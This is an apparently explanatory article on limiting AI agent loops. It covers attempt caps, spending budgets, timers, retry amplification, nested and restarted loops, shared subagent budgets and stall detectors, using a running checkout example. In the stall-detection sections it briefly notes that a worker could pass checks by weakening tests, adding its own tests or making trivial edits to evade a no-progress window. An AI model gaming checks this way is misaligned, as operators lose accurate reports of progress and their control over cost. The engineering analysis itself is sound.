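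## What do attempt caps, budgets and timers each limit?

The agent that lacked permission to write files stopped after four attempts, before anyone had worked out what was wrong. Attempt caps, budgets and timers don't require a diagnosis, because a program only has to compare one number with a maximum. Each limits something different, so a run can stay well under two of the limits while going far over the third.

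For this comparison, suppose the team with the checkout module has switched off its no-progress window, which would otherwise end some of the runs below earlier.

### Attempt caps

The controller keeps a counter of attempts and compares it with the cap before it starts another. With a cap of m, the loop makes at most m attempts. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove this by induction, and the argument is short:

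1. Before the first attempt, the counter is 0, which is the number of attempts so far.
2. If the counter matches the number of attempts at one point, it still matches after the next attempt, because the controller adds exactly one and nothing else changes the counter.
3. After m attempts, the counter is therefore m. The controller compares it with the cap and stops.

The other exits, including success, can only end the run sooner.

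The proof holds only if every attempt ends. If the worker waits forever for a reply during attempt 3, the counter stays at 2 and the controller never reaches the next comparison. Even a cap of 1 fails if the first attempt hangs, so a cap can't replace a timer.

An attempt cap and timers together limit a loop's total running time. If one timer ends every worker turn within T minutes and another ends every check within G minutes, then m attempts take at most m(T + G) minutes. With 12 attempts, 10 minutes per worker turn and 2 per check, the checkout loop would end within 144 minutes even if no attempt succeeded.

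Bhardwaj and colleagues also checked the count on one of their own loops, which repairs faulty records. They set the cap at 10 attempts and planted between 1 and 16 faulty records. The worker was a simple program that repaired one record per attempt. The runs with 12 and 16 records stopped at 10 attempts, and every other run took as many attempts as it had records. This tests only the controller's counting, not how well AI models work. The controller also writes a log entry when it stops at the cap, so a run of 10 attempts leaves 11 entries, and anyone who counted the entries would wrongly conclude that the cap had failed.

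A "maximum iterations" setting may count something other than attempts. In TanStack's toolkit for building AI applications, the *maxIterations* function counts the model's replies, or turns. A coding agent can easily take 30 turns on one attempt, so a limit of 12 might allow 12 complete attempts in one program and cut off the first attempt in another.

A turn isn't a fixed amount of work either. A model can request many tool calls in a single reply, such as reading twenty files, and the program can run them in parallel. This saves time and avoids nineteen further replies, but a cap of 3 turns could then allow 60 tool calls. To limit tool calls, TanStack recommends counting them separately, in code that runs before each call.

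### Budgets

In Strands Agents, a programmer can limit a run's output tokens or total tokens. LiteLLM is a gateway, a program separate from the agent that passes the agent's requests to the model provider. LiteLLM's *Agent Iteration Budgets* describes how the gateway can cap the number of model calls and the dollars spent in a session.

Before each call, LiteLLM compares the session's spending so far with the budget. If there is money left, it forwards the call and adds the cost afterwards. If the spending is over the budget, it refuses the call with error 429 ("too many requests"). In the documentation's example, LiteLLM refuses a call because a session with a $5.00 budget has already spent $5.0032. It allowed the previous call because the total was still within the budget, and that call took the total slightly over.

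If the calls run one at a time and none costs more than c, a budget of B that works like this allows spending of at most B + c. The excess is tiny when c is the price of one model call, but larger when the controller checks only between attempts. If each checkout attempt cost $2.30, the controller would start a ninth attempt after spending $18.40 on the first eight, and the run would end at $20.70. A program that must never exceed its budget has to calculate the most each call could cost and refuse the call if less than that amount remains.

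A budget also limits only the charges it counts. LiteLLM adds up the cost of model calls, so its total leaves out fees that a tool incurs with another company. In the Mandiant case, the agent made thousands of paid requests to other software, and a budget for model calls alone could have missed much of the cost.

#### Why a turn cap is a poor budget

A cap on model turns limits cost only roughly, because later turns usually cost more as the program resends the growing conversation. *Max Iterations Exceeded*, an error page from the data company Narrative, nevertheless describes such a cap as both a cost ceiling and a protection against runaway loops.

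Suppose the first turn sends a tokens and every turn adds d more to the history. Turn n then sends a + (n − 1)d tokens, and the total over n turns is:

```
total input = n × a  +  d × n(n − 1) / 2
```

The second term grows with the square of the number of turns. With a = 5,000 and d = 2,000, figures chosen for illustration, the totals are:

| Turns | Tokens sent on the last turn | Tokens sent in total |
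|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23,000 | 140,000 |
| 50 | 103,000 | 2.7 million |
| 100 | 203,000 | 10.4 million |

With ten times as many turns, an agent sends 74 times as many tokens. Providers often charge less for text they have processed recently, which lowers the bill but doesn't stop the growth. Starting each attempt with an empty context keeps that growth from carrying over to the next attempt, which is one reason every checkout attempt can cost about the same $2. Strands Agents can also drop or summarize old messages, and then the cost per turn levels off.

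A turn cap limits cost only loosely. No single call can exceed the model's context window, but ten turns with a 200,000-token window could still send 2 million tokens, about 14 times as many as the ten turns in the table.

#### Alerts and limits

A spending limit refuses the next call once costs pass a threshold, as LiteLLM does. A spending alert only sends somebody a message, which stops nothing unless a person or a program acts on it. Billing pages can make the two look alike.

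In the checkout loop's unattended weekend run, an alert set at $20 would have gone out at 6:50 p.m. on Friday, but if nobody read it until Monday morning, the bill would still have been $1,512. A $20 limit would have ended the run at 6:50 p.m. on Friday.

Prepaid credit can act as a limit too, but not if the account refills automatically, as Albergotti's did.

### Timers

A timer measures elapsed time, including time a program spends waiting without making attempts or running up charges. It can therefore catch a stuck call, but only if it can act while the call is running.

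Some timers can't interrupt a step that is already running. In Dreadnode, another toolkit for building agents, a programmer can set a maximum elapsed time as a stop condition. The program checks its stop conditions after each step, so the time limit can't end a step that never finishes.

Strands Agents comes closer. In an example from its documentation, a concurrent task sleeps for 30 seconds and then calls `cancel()`, which signals the agent to stop. The agent checks for this signal at certain points. It can interrupt a model's reply partway through, but in the Python version it lets most tools finish before it responds. In the TypeScript version, a running tool can respond to the signal if its author programmed it to. A hung tool that doesn't respond will keep the agent waiting past the 30 seconds.

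The controller can stop a tool that doesn't respond to a stop request by using an old technique, which is to run the tool as a separate process and have the operating system end that process. Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs on groups of computers, has a setting that ends a job at its deadline, whatever the job's code is doing.

Even then, the timer may end the agent's wait without stopping the job. When a tool runs on another company's server, Strands Agents can send a cancellation request, but the agent stops locally even if the server never confirms it. If the job continues, the company may charge for it.

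Some timers cover one call instead of a whole run. OpenAI's *Running agents*, a guide to the company's toolkit for building agents, describes an error that a program can raise when a tool exceeds its time limit. Such a timer helps meet the proof's condition that each attempt ends. It doesn't end the loop by itself, because a loop can make any number of calls that each finish within the limit.

A timer can also stop a run that is going well. If the model provider is overloaded and each attempt takes 20 minutes instead of 5, the checkout loop will reach its 90-minute limit during the fifth attempt.

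### Four failures of the checkout loop

The checkout team allows 12 attempts, $20 and 90 minutes. The table shows when each limit would end the run if it were the only one, assuming the timer can interrupt an attempt.

| Failure | 12 attempts | $20 | 90 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attempts fail at $2 and 5 minutes each | After 60 minutes and $24 | After 50 minutes and $20 | After 90 minutes and $36 |
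| A tool call hangs in the third attempt | Never | Never | After 90 minutes and about $4 |
| Attempts fail at once, at 1 cent and 2 seconds each | After 24 seconds and $0.12 | After 67 minutes and $20 | After 90 minutes and $27 |
| The first attempt makes 400 paid calls at 50 cents each | Only after $200 | After $20, if the program checks before each call | Only after $200 |

In a run of ordinary failures, the worker writes reasonable code, and the faulty delivery test rejects it each time. The budget ends the run after ten attempts. The cap would have allowed two more attempts, and the timer eight more.

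In the third attempt, the worker queries a test database that never replies. The controller's counts stay at two attempts and about $4, so only the timer can end this run. But the controller listed in the first section checks the clock only at the top of the loop, which it can't reach while the call hangs. The team needs a timer that runs alongside the worker.

**Instant failures.** If the worker's login has expired, each attempt fails within two seconds, and the cap ends the run in less than half a minute. The budget would end it too, but only after 2,000 attempts. If the failures cost nothing, the budget would never end the run, and the timer would allow 2,700 attempts. LiteLLM adds to its dollar total only after a successful call, so failed calls could leave that total unchanged. The separate limit on the number of calls is more useful here.

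A single attempt can be expensive. Suppose the worker requests delivery prices for 400 addresses from a paid service in one turn. The lookups take two minutes and cost $200. The controller counts this as one attempt, and it finishes well within the time limit. A budget that the controller checks only between attempts would stop the run after the $200 was spent, but one that it checks before each lookup could stop the run at 40 lookups.

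But checking the budget before each lookup isn't enough when lookups run in parallel. If the program sends all 400 at once and records each price only when the reply arrives, every lookup passes the check because the recorded spending is still zero. The program has to set aside 50 cents for each lookup before sending it. Then the first 40 use up the budget, and the program refuses the rest.

### Enforcing a limit inside an attempt

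A check that runs only between attempts can't interrupt an expensive or hung attempt, so stopping either requires a check during the attempt. How far a run can exceed its limit depends on how much time or money it can use before the next check.

Strands Agents checks its turn and token limits before each model call, which is more frequent than checking between attempts. But a single turn can exceed the token limit, and any tools the model has requested finish running before the next check, so all 400 lookups would go through. To stop them, a programmer would have to add a check before each tool call, and both Strands Agents and TanStack allow code to run at that point.

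When Strands Agents interrupts a reply in progress, it discards the partial text. It may also misreport the tokens used, because it closes the connection before the model provider has sent the final figures. A budget that relies on those figures could undercount. A limit that takes effect between turns leaves the conversation intact, so the program can continue it later with a higher limit. It therefore makes sense to stop between turns where possible and to interrupt only calls that could do serious damage before the next check.

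Bhardwaj and colleagues use two checks to enforce their time limit. The controller first checks whether any working time is left. If so, it passes the remaining time to the program that runs the worker, which waits for the shorter of two periods:

```
longest wait = min(time left in the run, time limit for one turn)
```

If the worker hasn't finished by then, the program ends it. The controller has to calculate the remaining time just before each attempt. An earlier version calculated it only once, during setup, so the allowance never shrank as the run went on. The researchers added the second check after finding that one of their loops could run well past its declared limit.

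The loop's author sets the time limit for the whole run, and the operator who deploys the loop sets the time limit for a single turn. The controller records which limit ended the attempt, because a run that used up its time calls for a different response than a turn that took too long.

With only the first check, an attempt that starts just before the deadline can run past it indefinitely. Bhardwaj and colleagues timed 31 turns by coding agents from four providers. Half of the turns took less than about 48 seconds, but the slowest took more than four and a half minutes.

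### Keeping time for a final summary

A run that stops abruptly at its limit can lose what the worker has learned. The next run then starts with the same files and budget but no record of what has already failed. A task that needs more than one run might never finish, no matter how many runs the team pays for.

One answer is to give the worker an extra turn after the deadline to write a summary. Bhardwaj and colleagues reject this because the real limit would then be the declared time plus however long the summary takes, and nobody can know that second figure in advance. Their rule takes the time for the summary out of the declared total. If W is the declared time and r is the reserve, then:

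```
(W − r)  +  r  =  W
  work    summary   declared total
```

If the checkout team reserves the last 5 of its 90 minutes for the worker's summary, no attempt may start after minute 85, and the controller ends any attempt still running then. An attempt that starts at minute 82 gets at most 3 minutes. The worker must finish its summary by minute 90.

The researchers require the reserve to be less than half of W because they want most of a run to go to the work, though the equation would hold for any reserve up to W. A summary that fails or hangs uses up the reserve but can't change how the run ended. If an operator uses the kill switch, there is no summary, because a person who stops a run by hand wants it to stop immediately.

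#### The checker's own time

The checker can keep running after the time limit W expires. Bhardwaj and colleagues allow this because an unfinished check gives no verdict, and they consider a verdict worth a few extra seconds. The checker has its own timeout, G, so they state the limit for the whole run as W + G.

With W = 90 and G = 2, the checkout run would end within 92 minutes. However, the researchers' software sets G equal to W by default, so a loop with a declared limit of 90 minutes could in theory run for 180. They acknowledge that this is generous and suggest a shorter checker timeout for anyone who needs a tighter limit.

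The proof gives a slightly tighter bound. The last check must start by W − r, when the working time ends, so it finishes by W − r + G. The run therefore ends by W or W − r + G, whichever is later. With a 5-minute reserve and a 2-minute checker timeout, the checkout run would end within 90 minutes after all.

A slow final check also uses up time meant for the summary. If the last attempt ends at minute 85 and the check takes 2 minutes, the worker has 3 minutes left to write the summary. If the check takes 5 minutes or more, the worker has no time to write one. A team that relies on the summary should make r exceed G by at least the time needed to write it.

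### Limits and defaults in current software

None of the five programs below sets a default for all three kinds of limit. The descriptions come from the programs' own documentation, except for OpenAI's default of 10 turns, which comes from Promptfoo's *OpenAI Agents*, a guide to testing such agents. The documentation is undated, and defaults can change between releases.

| Program | What it can limit | When the limit takes effect | Default |
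|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Model turns in a run; time for one tool call | When the run exceeds the turn cap; during the tool call | 10 turns |
| Strands Agents | Turns, output tokens and total tokens in one invocation | Before each new turn | No limit unless the programmer sets one |
| LiteLLM | Model calls and dollars in a session | Before each model call | No limit unless the operator sets one |
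| Dreadnode | Steps, model calls, tokens, dollars and elapsed time | After each step, for all but the hard cap on steps | Stop conditions are optional |
| Pydantic AI, when run on Temporal | Time for one activity, such as a model request | During the activity | 60 seconds |

The last row comes from Pydantic, which makes a toolkit for building agents. Temporal is a system that keeps long-running jobs going after a crash. The 60-second limit applies to each activity separately, not to the whole run.

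For OpenAI's toolkit, *Run Config* lists a turn cap among the options for a run, but no limit on the run's total money, tokens or time. The turn cap would stop both the ordinary failures and the instant failures, but not the expensive attempt, because the model can request all 400 lookups in one turn. According to Promptfoo, a programmer can also switch the turn cap off by setting it to "null".

When a run exceeds the turn cap, the toolkit raises an error. A programmer can replace the error with a final answer. OpenAI's example returns a message that the agent couldn't finish and needs a narrower request. This is more helpful to a user than an error, but a controller that treats every final answer as finished work could record the run as a success.

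A limit's scope matters as much as its size. The Strands Agents counters reset to zero with every invocation, and the LiteLLM counters expire after an hour by default. Either could allow far more than the stated limit when one loop runs inside another or a run is long.

Some programs calculate a default turn cap instead of using a fixed number. Bernstein's *Explicit max_turns on task create* describes a program that runs coding agents and sets the cap based on the task's complexity, the model's speed and the time allowed. A fast model gets more turns than a slow one in the same period. The task's creator can override the calculated cap with an exact number.

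Two recent harnesses cap repetition without limiting spending. DeepSeek's, from August 2026, leaves limits on tokens, price and elapsed time for later. Microsoft's Agent Framework has a similar component that caps iterations. Bhardwaj and colleagues checked its documentation, as revised on 12 August 2026, and found no limit on tokens or elapsed time that would take effect while the agent was working. Microsoft still labelled the looping feature experimental, so it may since have changed. A team using either harness as documented would have to add its own budget and timer to handle hung calls and expensive attempts.

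## Do the limits still hold when loops contain loops or restart?

Suppose the checkout team does add its own budget and timer. Those limits work for a single run of the loop. But the code underneath may retry failed calls, a larger loop may call this one, and a scheduler may restart it after it stops. Total usage and running time can then grow far beyond what anyone intended, even though no single part has exceeded its limit.

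### Retries multiply

Suppose a coding agent is capped at 20 turns and makes one model call per turn. The client library, which sends the calls to the model provider, tries each call up to 3 times. A developer who doesn't know this writes a wrapper that calls the library up to 3 times per turn. The agent can now make 20 × 3 × 3 = 180 calls. If each of the checkout loop's 12 attempts runs such an agent, the total could reach 2,160.

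Developers can easily miss this in ordinary use. Three rounds of three tries allow up to nine calls per turn, but if each call independently fails half the time, a turn takes about two on average. During an outage, every turn uses all nine. A program that gives up after one failed turn then stops at nine calls, but one that continues to the next turn can reach 180 over 20 turns.

*Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems* (Mehan and Saluja, 2026) examines the same effect in ordinary web services. If service A calls B, B calls C, and A and B each try three times, C could receive up to nine times its normal traffic. The study found retry code in 23 of 200 open-source Python projects, and none of the 23 coordinated retries between services.

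Their formula allowed for a tenfold rise in traffic, but in their simulations of a five-service chain, traffic rose by at most 34 percent, mainly because full queues turned requests away. The retries still did harm. When three services failed together, 41.5 percent of requests succeeded with standard retries, compared with 55.4 percent without retries.

AI agents have similar layers. The evaluation software in *LongSearchEval* (2026), a test of long web searches, has a retry setting of 5 for model requests. It also allows up to three tries at recovering a malformed response, two tries at running a failed batch, and three automatic resumes from a saved checkpoint. These limits multiply to allow at least 90 requests, but one fault is unlikely to trigger them all because they handle different faults. By contrast, if the model writes an action in the wrong format and the program can't repair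 it, the error uses up one of the agent's ordinary turns, so it can't add to the total.

In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, Joshi (2026) recommends one limit on time and attempts for each failure episode, which runs from the first failure until an answer arrives. Joshi's harness tries a request three times in each of six rounds, 18 times in all, and a deadline and a cap on rounds keep the total finite. In one test, the cap ended the episode after about 260 seconds, while the screen still displayed a ten-minute wait.

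A limit on each episode doesn't limit the number of episodes, so the whole run also needs a limit. The best place to count calls is below all the code that retries them. A gateway such as LiteLLM counts the calls that reach it, including any retries by the agent's own software.

### An inner cap doesn't bound an outer loop

A cap on an inner loop limits only one run of that loop. Suppose an evaluator reads an agent's report and sends it back whenever the report isn't good enough. If the agent has a cap of 10 turns, it gets another 10 each time. With five rejections it can use up to 60 turns, and if the evaluator never approves the report, there is no limit. Hou and colleagues therefore don't count an inner turn cap as an effective bound on an outer evaluation cycle unless it also limits that cycle.

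One project they examined, LiteRAG, has a planner with one loop inside another. The inner loop keeps asking the model for a plan until the program can read the reply, and the outer loop asks again if the plan is rejected. Neither loop has a limit. Capping only the inner loop at three requests wouldn't be enough, because each rejected plan would restart it with three more.

If both loops have caps, the worst case is the product of the two caps. That is finite, but the team should calculate it before deciding that each cap is reasonable.

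### Two steps that repair each other

Larger jobs often consist of several steps, each a loop with its own checker and attempt cap. A later step may fail because an earlier one did poor work, so some systems let the later step send the work back, which Bhardwaj and colleagues call a repair. The earlier step needs new attempts to redo the work, so a repair has to reset its attempt count. This breaks the simple counting argument that a single loop must stop, because that argument relies on a count that never goes back.

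Suppose one step of the checkout job writes the code and another writes the tests. The test step works from an old price list that, unlike the specification, charges for delivery on orders of exactly $50. The code step can't pass the tests, so it sends them back. The test step rewrites them from the same price list, finds that the code still fails, and sends the code back.

The team allows each step two repairs, but a step's counters reset whenever it restarts. The code step uses one repair and has one left. The test step then uses one of its own, which restarts the code step with two. The steps can alternate like this forever without either running out of repairs.

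Counting repairs separately for each step, which Bhardwaj and colleagues blame, causes the problem only when combined with the reset. If the two counters were never reset, the exchange would end after four repairs. In the researchers' formal model, work can only go back to an earlier step, so two steps can't repair each other directly. But a repair also restarts every step that depends on the earlier one, including the step that asked for the repair. If the restart also reset that step's repair count, that step alone could keep the job going forever.

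### One repair count for the whole job

Their remedy is a single number, R, that limits repairs across the whole job and never resets. If the steps have attempt caps m₁, m₂ and so on, then:

```
total attempts ≤ (R + 1) × (m₁ + m₂ + ...)
```

The proof uses two numbers, the repairs left and the attempts left. Each attempt reduces the attempts left without changing the repairs left. A repair always reduces the repairs left, though it may increase the attempts left. Since there can be at most R repairs, and the attempts left can only fall between them, the job must end. It makes at most R + 1 passes through the steps, and each pass uses no more attempts than the sum of the caps.

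With caps of 10, 5 and 5 and R = 2, the limit is 3 × 20 = 60 attempts. In the worst case, the third step uses its last attempt, fails, and sends the work back to the first:

| Point in the job | Repairs left | Attempts left | Attempts made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 20 | 0 |
| End of first pass | 2 | 0 | 20 |
| After first repair | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| End of second pass | 1 | 0 | 40 |
| After second repair | 0 | 20 | 40 |
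| End of third pass | 0 | 0 | 60 |

The true maximum is often lower. If the third step could only send work back to the second, each repair would add at most 10 attempts, for a total of 40. Bhardwaj and colleagues chose the looser formula because an operator can work it out from the job's settings file before the job starts. It also shows how repairs raise the maximum cost, which at $2 an attempt is $120 for R = 2 and $440 for R = 10. Their software caps R and rejects a job whose steps give different values of R.

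The theorem assumes that every worker turn and every check ends, which requires timers, and that no step is waiting for a person. It limits the number of attempts but not the model calls within each one, so a single attempt can still contain 180 calls. It also doesn't guarantee useful work. In one of the researchers' own loops, the agent process returned nothing, and the loop used every attempt and then stopped, as the theorem guarantees.

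The paper is a preprint by the people who built the system. Readers can check the proof, but the evidence that the software follows it comes from the builders' own tests. When the builders wrote out the procedure for the proof, they found that they had tested only one of the three rules the proof depended on. One of the untested rules protected the repair count from a crash.

### Restarts

The controller in the first section keeps its attempt count in memory. Suppose the checkout tests use so much memory that the whole program crashes during every third attempt, and a supervisor program restarts it. The count resets to zero each time and never gets near the cap of 12. The worker's files survive, so the loop appears to be continuing normally.

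The count, the money spent and the start time have to be stored somewhere that survives the crash, such as a file or a database. Bhardwaj and colleagues keep a ledger, a file to which the program only adds records, and count the repairs from it. When they removed this rule and ran their test again, it never finished, because each restart gave the job a new allowance of repairs.

The controller should also save the new count before the worker starts. If it saves the count only after an attempt, and every attempt crashes the program, the saved count stays at zero. Joshi's harness similarly logs each action with outside effects before carrying it out.

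Saved counts don't help if a scheduler starts a new run instead of resuming the old one. Suppose a scheduler launches the checkout loop every hour until the module is finished. Each run stops correctly at its $20 budget after 50 minutes, and ten minutes later the next one starts with a new $20 budget. From six on Friday evening to nine on Monday morning, that makes 63 runs and $1,260. With no limits, the same weekend cost $1,512.

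To prevent this, the team has to attach the limit to the task. Each new run would look up what the checkout module has already cost and would not start if the money is gone. Whoever corrects the delivery test can then grant a new allowance. The team can also cap the number of relaunches, as *LongSearchEval* does with its limit of three automatic resumes.

LiteLLM's gateway keeps the counts outside the agent's process, so they survive if the agent crashes. But the caller chooses the session identifier the counts belong to, so a run relaunched with a new identifier gets a new allowance. An operator can make the gateway reject calls without an identifier, but this doesn't force two runs of the same task to share one. To keep the counts from one run to the next, the scheduler has to pass on the task's identifier, and the operator has to extend the default one-hour expiry, which could otherwise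 clear the counts between hourly runs.

### Subagents and a shared budget

An agent may hand parts of its work to subagents, which are other agents it starts, often several at once. Giving each subagent a spending limit doesn't limit their total spending. *AIP* (2026) describes a protocol in which one agent gives another a digital credential to spend, say, up to 50 cents. The protocol doesn't keep a running balance, so ten such credentials allow $5 of spending. It leaves tracking the total to whatever program runs the agents.

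Subagents that share a single balance can still overspend it if they check it at the same moment, just as the parallel delivery lookups could. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, reproduced this fault in a small Python program, and the subagents overspent in all 30 runs. Three corrected versions never overspent in 30 runs each. One of them used a lock, which lets only one subagent at a time check the balance and deduct from it. The repetitions add little because the faulty program makes the same mistake every time, but the experiment shows that a lock is enough to prevent this fault. Khan also collected 110 reports about agent budgets from public issue trackers, 63 of them confirmed overruns, and classified 11 of the 110 as delegation problems. Khan deliberately searched for such failures, so the collection doesn't show how common they are.

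The parent can instead split its budget. Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, require the parent's own spending and its subagents' budgets to add up to no more than the parent's budget. A parent with $20 that gives two subagents $6 each has $8 left for itself. If a subagent splits its $6 in the same way, all the agents together still can't spend more than $20. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) proves this by working upwards from the agents that have no subagents. Retries and revised plans draw on the same money, so they can't push the total past the limit.

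A spending limit shared with subagents holds only if the subtraction is right. *Concordat* (2026), a toolkit for building agents, subtracts a subagent's allowance from its parent's when the parent hands over work. An early version accepted negative allowances, so a parent with $10 could give a subagent minus $5 and end up with $15. The developers fixed this in the next release.

Splitting can leave money unused with a subagent that finishes early, so the parent may want it back. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, show how a refund can go wrong. A parent may make two payments and gives one to each of two subagents, A and B:

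1. B makes its payment.
2. A sends a payment request, but the reply gets lost.
3. The controller's timer expires. It assumes that A has failed and returns A's payment to the parent.
4. The parent gives that payment to B, and B uses it.
5. A's original request goes through after all, which makes three payments on a budget of two.

Every allocation was within the budget, but the controller wrongly treated a missing reply as proof that nothing had happened. Zhu and Wang propose saving a reservation before sending the request and keeping the money reserved until there is reliable evidence of the outcome. Their method stayed within the budget in simulated crashes, duplicate messages and late completions, but they haven't tested it in a live system. If the outcome never becomes known, that part of the budget stays locked or the controller writes it off, even if no payment took place.

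## How can a loop tell that it has stopped making progress?

Even a budget that survives restarts and lost replies measures only what a run uses, and a run can use all of it without making progress. Suppose the checkout suite has 40 tests. The worker passes 31 on its first attempt, 37 on its second and 39 on its third. The last test is the faulty delivery test, so the count stays at 39. The $20 budget ends the run after ten attempts, and the last seven don't improve the result. If the team switches its no-progress window of 3 back on, the controller stops after attempt 6, the third in a row without improvement, and saves $8.

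This works because the checkout tests give the controller a score. Many loops have no score, so their detectors have to rely on weaker signs.

### Six signs of a stalled run

The table runs from the signs that are easiest to check to those that demand the most.

| Sign | Typical rule | False alarm | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical actions or outputs | The same action gives the same result four times in a row | A worker keeps checking whether a slow build has finished | A worker changes one detail of a useless command each time |
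| Alternation between two states | Two steps alternate: A, B, A, B | A worker goes back and forth between two files to compare them | A cycle of three steps |
| The same error returning | The error is unchanged after five repairs | Several faults cause the same error, and the worker is removing them one by one | Each failed repair causes a new error |
| No change in files | Three steps in a row change nothing | A worker reads a large codebase before editing it | A worker adds a blank line and later deletes it |
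| No rise in a score | Three attempts bring no new best score | A rewrite breaks many tests before it fixes them | A worker raises the score by weakening the tests |
| Similar meaning between drafts | Two successive revisions barely change the text | Changing one word corrects the answer | Drafts keep switching between two wrong answers |

The five-repair rule comes from *RegoMender* (2026), which describes a program that repairs policies written in the Rego language. When the error stays the same for five iterations, the program restores the code from before the stall and has a model work out why the repairs failed. The worker then tries a different approach. This may help the run succeed, but it doesn't end the run, so the loop still needs a cap.

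*LocalLSTC* (2026) describes an agent that operates a computer's graphical interface. If three consecutive steps change nothing on the screen and the agent is still working on the same subgoal, the program counts a stall. Three stalls in a row end the task as a failure. The program counts a different subgoal as progress, so an agent that kept proposing new subgoals could avoid this rule without changing anything on the screen.

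A stretch without changes is weak evidence that a loop has stopped making progress, since a worker may need to read for a long time before it edits anything. *Research-Native by Construction* (2026) describes an agent for long scientific projects that uses two counters. One counts turns that repeat the previous turn exactly and also leave the project's files and shared notes unchanged. It triggers a warning at three and ends the run at six. The other counts all turns that leave no lasting change, whatever the model writes. It produces a notice every fifteen turns but never ends the run.

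### How OpenHands detects a stuck agent

OpenHands' *Agent Stuck Detector*, a documentation page for an open-source coding agent, describes a detector that is on by default and can halt a run. It looks for five patterns:

- The same action produces the same result at least four times.
- The same action leads to an error at least three times.
- The agent sends at least three messages in a row without user input or meaningful progress.
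- Two different steps alternate for at least six cycles.
- The conversation repeatedly causes context-window errors.

The detector ignores differences such as event numbers when it compares two actions, but it does compare the thoughts the model wrote alongside them. It may therefore miss a model that repeats a command but words its thought differently each time.

The documentation itself gives a simple example of a false alarm. A user asks the agent to run `ls`, which lists the files in a folder, five times in a row. After the fourth time, the detector marks the agent as stuck, although the agent is doing what the user asked.

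In the checkout loop, the detector would probably miss the stall. The worker edits the delivery code, runs the tests, sees one failure, and tries a different edit. Since the edits differ, no action repeats and no two steps alternate. The detector also examines only the history since the last user message. If the outer loop sends its prompt as a new user message for each attempt, the detector begins each one with an empty history.

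Vstorm's *Stuck Loop Detection*, the documentation for an agent toolkit, describes a detector with shorter thresholds, which triggers after three identical calls or a single search-read-search-read sequence. That catches a stuck worker sooner, but it could also stop one that rereads a file because the program has dropped the earlier copy from its context. OpenRouter's *Doom Loop Detection* describes a detector that doesn't reset its count of repeats when the user sends a new message. OpenRouter lists loops with changing inputs among the cases it misses.

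A detector can also send the model a warning instead of ending the run. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) tested a harness that detects repeated failures and repeated reading without an edit, then prompts the model to try something else. The harness also shortened old tool results and corrected some faulty commands. With a small context window, the model solved 72 of 169 coding tasks, compared with 43 without these changes. Lewis didn't test the features separately, so the warnings may have contributed little to the improvement.

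### What a window adds to an attempt cap

Let m be the attempt cap, w the no-progress window, and j the last attempt that made progress, or 0 if none did. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that a run then makes at most this many attempts:

```
min(m, w + j)
```

If attempt j is the last to make progress, each later attempt adds one to the count of attempts without progress. The count reaches w after attempt j + w, and the controller then stops the run unless the cap has already ended it. In the checkout loop, j and w are both 3, so the run lasts at most six attempts.

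The researchers tested the formula on their record-repairing loop, with w = 3 and m = 10. The worker was a deterministic script that they set to make progress on its first 0, 1, 2 or 4 attempts and then stall. The runs stopped after 3, 4, 5 and 7 attempts respectively, as the formula predicted. Because the stalls were scripted, the test confirms the controller's arithmetic but doesn't show whether the window would detect a stalled AI model.

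Nobody knows which attempt will be the last to make progress until the run is over, so a no-progress window can't lower the maximum number of attempts a team has to plan for. For example, a loop with a cap of 12 attempts and a window of 3 can still use all 12 if the worker makes progress on attempt 9.

Bhardwaj and colleagues also define progress in two ways. Their proof relies on the checker's evidence, but elsewhere they describe the window as a count of consecutive attempts that change nothing. For the checkout loop, the choice makes a large difference. The worker rewrites the delivery code on every attempt, so a window that looks for changed files never fires, and the budget ends the run after ten attempts instead of six. (In an earlier version of the researchers' software, a bug kept the window from firing at all for most kinds of worker.)

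### Change without improvement

A worker can get past a window of 3 just by changing something trivial, such as a comment, on every second attempt. The count of unchanged attempts then alternates between 1 and 0 and never reaches 3, so without a cap or a budget, the run goes on forever.

A score is less likely to mislead the controller, but it still can if the controller compares each score only with the previous one. If the worker alternates between 38 and 39 passing tests, the score rises on every second attempt, so the controller never stops. The controller in the first section compares each score with the best so far, so it counts 39 as an improvement only once.

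With a fixed set of tests, that rule alone eventually ends the run. The best score can rise from 0 to 39 in at most 39 steps, and each step can take up to three attempts. Three more attempts without progress then end the run, for a maximum of 39 × 3 + 3 = 120 attempts. At $2 each, that is $240, twelve times the team's budget. If the worker can add its own tests, there is no such limit, because it can keep raising the number that pass.

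A noisy score weakens the rule further. If a second model grades the work and its grades vary by chance, an unchanged draft may occasionally get a new best score and reset the window.

Like an attempt cap, a window still needs a timer to end an attempt that hangs.

### When drafts stop changing in meaning

Some loops produce text rather than code, and two drafts can use different words for the same answer. Shrivastava (2026), in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, tested a detector that compares their meaning. One model writes an answer, a critic comments on it, and the writer revises it. After each round, a separate program converts the draft into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. It then calculates the distance from the previous draft:

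```
distance = 1 − cosine of the angle between the two embeddings
```

A distance of 0 means the embeddings point in the same direction. The detector stops the loop when the distance stays below 0.06 for two rounds in a row. For one question about plant genera, the distances were 0.144, 0.027 and 0.007, so the loop stopped at round 4.

An earlier version of the project claimed a mathematical guarantee that the drafts would settle on a single answer. Shrivastava withdrew the claim, because nobody has proved that a language model's revisions must keep getting smaller. In the experiment they got smaller on average, but they shrank in every round in only about 5 percent of runs. A maximum number of rounds, set to six in the experiment, guarantees that the loop ends even if every other stopping rule is switched off.

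To compare stopping rules fairly, Shrivastava generated all six rounds for each question once and then worked out where each rule would have stopped. On 60 test questions, the results relative to always running six rounds were:

| Stopping rule | Average rounds | Change in tokens | Change in quality score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two successive small changes in meaning | 3.9 | −38% | −0.004 |
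| Always stop after three rounds | 3.0 | −53% | +0.001 |
| Keep the first draft | 1.0 | −86% | +0.030 |
| Changes in meaning, critic's approval, and a quality score after every round | 2.4 | +129% | −0.004 |

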